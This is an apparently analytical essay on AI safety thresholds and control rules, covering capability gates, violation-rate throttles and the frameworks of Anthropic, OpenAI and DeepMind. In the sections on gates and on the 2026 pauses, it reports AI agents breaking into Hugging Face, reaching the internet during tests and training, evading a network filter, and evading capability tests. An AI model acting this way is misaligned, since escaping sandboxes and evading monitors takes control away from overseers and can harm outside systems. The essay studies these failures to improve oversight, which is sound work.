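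METR's latest results support part of this criticism. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on some measures after METR added much longer tasks, but that models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

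On balance, the evidence for faster growth at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for sudden jumps in general capability. Faster growth alone is enough to change the rule. If capability doubles every two months instead of every four, a three-month lag lowers the highest safe threshold from 59% of the dangerous level to 35%. A company can plan for that change, but not in the same way for a jump in one dangerous skill, which a smooth overall index doesn't rule out.

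Uncertainty this wide also makes it hard to say when a model has crossed a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August risk report said that its models had not reached that point. METR's estimate of the speedup for October was about 2, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later, and a score that doubles every 89 days would have more than doubled in that time.

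### Starting the record again

A trailing window has a simpler problem when the company changes models. On the first Monday after a switch, three of the four weeks in the invented company's window cover the old model's work. The count of 8 is accurate, but 30,000 of the 40,000 tasks behind it provide no evidence about the agents now running. The new agents keep the old model's permissions and are credited with its good record.

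Frequent releases make this worse. METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its tracker between 4 February and 10 April 2026. If a company adopted new models at that pace, every twelve-week window would include work from more than one.

The company could reset the record to zero and start the new model at a lower autonomy level. By the rule of three, it would then need 15,000 tasks without a violation to show that the new agents stay below the normal rate of 2 violations in 10,000 tasks. That takes only a week and a half, but a new model exactly as good as the old one would average 3 violations in 15,000 tasks and have only a 5% chance of having none. Even a model with half the old violation rate would pass just 22% of the time.

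A more practical standard allows some violations and requires only that the new model's violation rate be less than twice the old model's, which means below 4 in 10,000. The table assumes that violations follow a Poisson distribution and shows each limit at 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Weeks of work | Limit on the violation rate | Chance that a model as good as the old one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
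| None in 15,000 tasks | 1.5 | 2 in 10,000 | 5% |
| None in 7,500 tasks | 0.75 | 4 in 10,000 | 22% |
| 9 or fewer in 40,000 tasks | 4 | 4 in 10,000 | 72% |
| 15 or fewer in 60,000 tasks | 6 | 4 in 10,000 | 84% |

As with any throttled agents, the count has to include refused merges that would have been violations.

Four weeks seems the best compromise, but it is expensive if models change often. A company that adopts a new model every eight weeks would keep its agents throttled at least half the time, at a cost of about $260,000 a year. It could instead keep the old model, whose record still applies, on the work that needs the most autonomy and give the new model half of all tasks under supervision. The new model would then need eight weeks to complete 40,000 tasks, by which time the next model would have arrived, so a company that adopts every new model immediately can't rely on a long record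 to justify its agents' permissions.

The rule also has to state which changes reset the record. A new model clearly should. Changes to the software around a model are harder to classify, but they can matter too. METR ran the same tasks on the same models with two different evaluation systems, and two of the five models scored significantly higher on the older one. Resetting the record after every edited instruction would keep the agents on probation permanently. It may be reasonable to reset it for a new model or tool and to run a short set of standard tests after smaller changes.

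### Gates and Mehta's hybrid

With a gate, the company tests a new model before giving it any permissions. The model may score ten times as high as its predecessor, but its agents have no autonomy yet, so there is no lag during which they could misuse it. The threshold therefore needs no allowance for $J$, however large the next jump is, but it still needs one for errors in the test. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which would suggest a gate at about half the dangerous level.

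Choosing what to test is harder. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". At the time, most tests were much easier than the dangerous acts they were meant to represent. A model that failed them was clearly far from having the dangerous capability, but a pass showed very little. For example, answering questions about biological weapons is much easier than guiding an amateur through making one.

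Karnofsky therefore proposes *limit evals*, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. A model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. These tests are slow and costly, so a developer would first use cheaper ones that any dangerous model should pass. Karnofsky argues that if a model also passes the limit eval, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, since no better test remains. The same reasoning supports treating a model that reaches METR's 16-hour ceiling as having crossed the threshold.

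In Mehta's hybrid, slow indicators set the basic level of control, which tightens as soon as a model crosses the declared threshold on a dangerous-capability test. If the invented company's new model crossed that threshold, its agents would need approval for every merge from the first day, even with a violation count of 8. The count would still matter afterwards, because it could reveal bad behaviour that the test had missed.

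Mehta keeps the trailing measures partly because thresholds tied only to capability milestones could encourage laboratories to race past them or conceal their progress. He wants the window to match the speed at which AI capabilities double, from weeks to a few quarters, and the arithmetic supports him. If a score doubles every four months, its average over a trailing window of $W$ months is this share of the current value:

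$$\frac{1 - 2^{-W/4}}{(W/4)\ln 2}$$

A three-month average is 78% of the current score, and a twelve-month average is 42%. With a further three months of lag, a company would need to set its threshold at 46% of the dangerous level if it used the three-month average, or 25% if it used the twelve-month average.

Using the test and the trailing measures together is better than using either alone, and a company could do this without settling whether capabilities jump. If capabilities grow smoothly, the test will rarely add to what the trailing measures already show, but if they jump, it is the company's only chance to act before the new model has a track record.

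### What gates miss

Testers may miss a dangerous capability because they run too few attempts. METR runs each task six times. A model that can carry out a dangerous task on one attempt in five has a 26% chance of failing all six, and one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 94% chance. An agent fleet that handles 10,000 tasks a week gets many more attempts than the testers did. Running the most dangerous tasks 21 times would reduce the 26% chance to below 1%, but a limit eval is expensive to repeat that often.

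Gates also depend on someone deciding when a model has been deployed. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the US and UK government institutes tested models only before external release and could not track the ones that laboratories used internally. The resulting delay is part of what they call *adaptation lag*, in which safety measures and governments fall behind changing capabilities. One remedy they suggest is to evaluate internal models continuously. At Anthropic, for example, researchers were using the three unreleased models, which were more capable than any the public could test.

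Even a perfect capability test measures only what a model can do. An agent with modest skills and broad permissions can still delete a database by mistake. The violation count and the monitors have to cover these cases, as well as models that recognise the test or gain new tools after passing it.

Finally, agents can cause harm before they reach the deployment gate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and others had found a way onto the internet during training runs. Training and testing, when the company knows least about the model, therefore have to take place at the lowest autonomy level, with no internet connection and a monitor that can stop the run.

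## What company rules say and what laboratories did in 2026

The rules that AI laboratories publish are mostly gates. A company names capabilities it considers dangerous, then lists the safeguards it must have before it releases a model with those capabilities or, in the worst cases, before it continues developing one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents that come closest to a trigger.

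| Rule | Indicator and threshold | Updated | Required action | Who decides | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended computers | Before any deployment that might reach the level | Safeguards before release, tighter security during development | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
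| OpenAI, Critical | A model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | As above, and during development if forecasts justify it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above | As above |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Widely trusted AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Publish the systems' capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty is only to report |
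| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | As above | Pursue public goals for security, logging and alignment, and delay development in some competitive situations | As above, plus the board and a trust if rivals' risks are a main part of the case | If Anthropic is delaying because it leads, the delay ends when it loses a significant lead |

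None of these rules automatically reduces what an agent may do without approval. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as *indicative thresholds*. When a model scores above one, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the score against other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. Anthropic no longer specifies tests in advance, because it thinks AI is changing too fast for that.

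The required actions also concern development and safeguards much more than permissions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can cite restricted permissions as one argument that a misaligned model couldn't do serious harm. Anthropic includes restrictions on internal use in its recommendations for the whole industry. If the invented company adopted either document and its agents' violations then tripled, it would have no instruction to withdraw the merge permission. The closest provision is OpenAI's promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for that review.

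Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, is closer to a trigger with several steps. Its most serious thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels below some of them. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company assesses a model that reaches a tracked level and applies proportionate mitigation before it reaches a critical one. This gives the company some time to prepare. But crossing the threshold again leads to an assessment, and people decide what changes as a result.

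Such rules are common across the industry, at least in name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 8 of 12 company policies include conditions for halting development and 9 specify how often evaluations should be run.

Anthropic found it hard to keep to a fixed testing schedule. Its first policy, in 2023, required evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and the company concluded that the schedule was pushing its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In October 2024 it moved to an assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold because, it said, nobody could estimate such a buffer confidently, which was probably true. But if capability doubles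 every four months, a six-month gap between tests requires a threshold at about 35% of the dangerous level, and a sixfold buffer would have been more than enough.

### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a slow indicator. A model reaches the threshold when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, which is the slow one, is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

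A 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this fires too late, that OpenAI certifies itself and that nobody can measure the indicator. It puts the progress that would accumulate before the trigger fires at about three years. The calculation is simple. Read "several months" as six, and assume that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight and then stays there:

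$$5 \times 6 \text{ months} = 30 \text{ months of progress at the 2024 pace}$$

That is two and a half years, so "about three" is a little high. Reaching three years would take just over seven months. But assuming an overnight jump is generous to OpenAI. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, that year alone would bring three years of progress, and the next six months would bring another two and a half.

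Six months at OpenAI's figure of four weeks per generation would produce about six and a half model generations. If capability doubled every four months at the 2024 pace, 30 months of progress would be 7.5 doublings, or a factor of about 180. A lasting fourfold speed-up would never trigger the lagging indicator, even though it would bring four years of progress every year.

On self-certification, the critique points out that the system card for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, listed external evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only when the company decides that a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

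The complaint about measurement seems right too. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare generations or say how many months "several" is. Even with definitions, a reading of 5 could mean anything from about 3 to 7.5 if it had the same relative error as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the lagging indicator, because the leading indicator alone is enough to meet the Critical threshold. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. A model reaches the earlier High threshold when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Requiring several months of evidence makes sense for an indicator meant to catch what the others missed, since one fast generation could be luck or the result of a large new data centre.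 In August 2026, OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence about a different Critical threshold. It concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its model Astra, and it tightened controls.

This reply works better for hacking than for self-improvement. Outsiders can run tests of hacking ability, but the framework describes the leading indicator of self-improvement in four words and gives no benchmark. When a model crosses the High threshold for self-improvement, the framework requires only better security controls. The earlier steps therefore depend on OpenAI's willingness to make a judgement against its own interests, and the rule gives a number only for the last step.

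The critique proposes a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as determined by an independent body. The independent body is the better part of this proposal. Two months is about 330 hours of work, 28 times the horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If the horizon doubled every four months, a model would reach the threshold in about 19 months. But METR's tasks had a 16-hour ceiling in May, so somebody would first have to build a much longer test to measure a two-month horizon.

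### Anthropic's twofold measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the normal pace of progress. Six months at that pace bring 12 months of progress, compared with 30 under OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic also doesn't require the speed-up to last, because it can declare the threshold crossed when it observes *or expects* a doubling.

Anthropic has twice changed its definition of what must double since February. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year,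 for a combined gain of 9×. A year at double speed has to include two such years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81×.

The July version requires progress to be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. For example, if the expected pace on a capability index were 10 points a year and the fastest observed pace were 15, the threshold would be 30 points a year, triple the expected pace. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the change and that continuing the trend would lead to further acceleration.

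Anthropic made this revision after discussing a case in which AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose the index would rise only 5 points a year without AI tools, perhaps because good training data is running out, and the tools restore the earlier rate of 10. AI then doubles the rate of progress without raising it above its earlier level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because the trend might simply continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but a company in this position would depend on its AI systems for half its progress and would have a lot to lose if they sabotaged the research. The rule on misaligned systems therefore has to cover this case. Anthropic concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

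Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier than OpenAI's, but crossing it triggers a weaker response. OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would pursue its goals for security and monitoring, and seek an outside review if it had to remove important information from its public Risk Report. It would have to delay development only if it had clear evidence of a lead over its rivals, or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals had contained their own risks and it had not yet matched them. An early threshold with a weak response can still be a useful warning, but it does not function as a throttle.

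### An outside assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, based on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. It gives a score, supporting quotations and a reason for each company on each criterion, so anyone who disagrees can check the evidence.

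The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
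| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Thresholds are part of risk analysis, where even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. If a company hasn't stated how much risk it would accept, outsiders can't tell whether its thresholds are too high.

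Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies than to outsiders who want to hold those companies accountable.

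The scores reflect only what companies have promised in writing, and the researchers checked whether each commitment was present without judging how good it was. Campos and Papadatos helped write the benchmark and are also among the assessors, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose marks for not following theirs. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. These limits do little to weaken the finding about risk tolerance, because a missing number is easy to verify.

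### The pauses of 2026

The laboratories restricted their own models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The main source for August is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the 18th. Anthropic described its restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times in the table, is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

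| Company and start | What set it off | What the company restricted | How long it lasted and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet during tests | Hacking tests, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
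| OpenAI, 7 August | Test results and expert opinion on Astra's hacking ability | Work with Astra, and other hacking-related work, that did not meet new security rules | Ended separately for each type of work once it met the rules, with much still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, by August | The attack and the Astra findings | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
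| OpenAI, by August | The attack and the Astra findings | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August, with smaller runs first to check behaviour and safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got past a network filter | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No restart reported by early October |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the end date for the largest run. The Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the agent evaded the filter during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no number or date for resuming training, saying it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

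Every restriction in the table followed a particular event or a judgement about a particular model. No company announced that a monthly violation rate had crossed a threshold. The Astra case comes closest, because OpenAI compared a model's capabilities with a threshold it had written down in advance, but it was assessing one new model rather than responding to a measure that had climbed over several months. OpenAI also said that rapid progress in its internal research added urgency.

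This is weaker evidence against slow indicators than it looks. The restrictions come from only two companies, and several have the same cause, so they amount to perhaps three or four independent cases. Companies also have more reason to announce a pause after a public incident than after a bad month in their internal statistics. A team might well have cut an agent's permissions because its error rate was rising, without anyone outside hearing about it. Still, the large, public restrictions of 2026 did not need a slow indicator, and the events behind them were too serious to wait for one.

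The pauses were also blunter than the throttle described earlier, since most stopped a whole category of work. OpenAI's July restriction was the closest to a throttle because it depended on whether a run could execute code or reach the internet. Work then resumed in stages as it met new security requirements, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research. That is a good order because such research helps to decide whether the rest can safely resume. But nobody had written the conditions for resuming before the pause began, so OpenAI had to design them while it was losing research time.

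OpenAI's response to Astra also shows how much room for interpretation a written rule can leave. The framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. This satisfied the framework only if those rules counted as the required safeguards, which was for OpenAI to decide. In 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it said Astra might have reached that level. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI formally named Astra its first Critical model in hacking on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most dangerous hacking abilities restricted.

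One new rule from August does specify a fixed action in advance. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

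The new rule reverses the burden of proof, so any uncertainty among the on-call staff in June would have been a reason to stop the run. The process should take about an hour, compared with weeks for a violation count. That may still be too slow for incidents like Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which did its damage in about that time. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored model uses.

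An event triggers the pause, but people still carry it out, and it applies to one activity, not to the autonomy level of every agent running the same model. Even so, a 30-minute limit with a default action is the most precise commitment OpenAI published about pausing in 2026.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a more demanding rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

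The pledge had always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct them.

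Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals' models carry a 5% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's would add 1%. Pausing would leave the total at 5%, so carrying on lowers it only if Anthropic's research and example bring the rivals' risk below 4%. Anthropic's presence therefore has to make its rivals safer by more than its own models add, which is much harder to demonstrate than being safer than they are.

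A second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic was already finding such judgements difficult. The old rules required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with the twofold measure. Anthropic explained its reasoning openly, and the old threshold may have been unworkable, but a threshold offers no protection if the company replaces it just as its models get close.

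The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and would have attracted much more attention than a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies deployment.

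They nevertheless came to view the decision more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and said why. Using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the pledge openly, partly because it kept its existing safeguards and its new Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

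They are probably right that an honest policy is better than a pledge the company would not have kept. But that is more an argument against relying on the old pledge than an argument for the new policy. Five months later, Anthropic did restrict particular tests and training environments, without a pledge that required it. Stopping development of a whole model while a rival catches up would hurt the company far more, and the policy now leaves that decision to the company except in the competitive situations it lists.

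OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but with more conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still allows very weak safeguards if the rival has almost none.

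Both companies therefore have a reason to want rules that also bind their competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios. Anthropic goes further in its policy, recommending that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for such regulation. It would remove the excuse that rivals are doing less, and it would take the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold away from the company, which loses money by deciding that it has.
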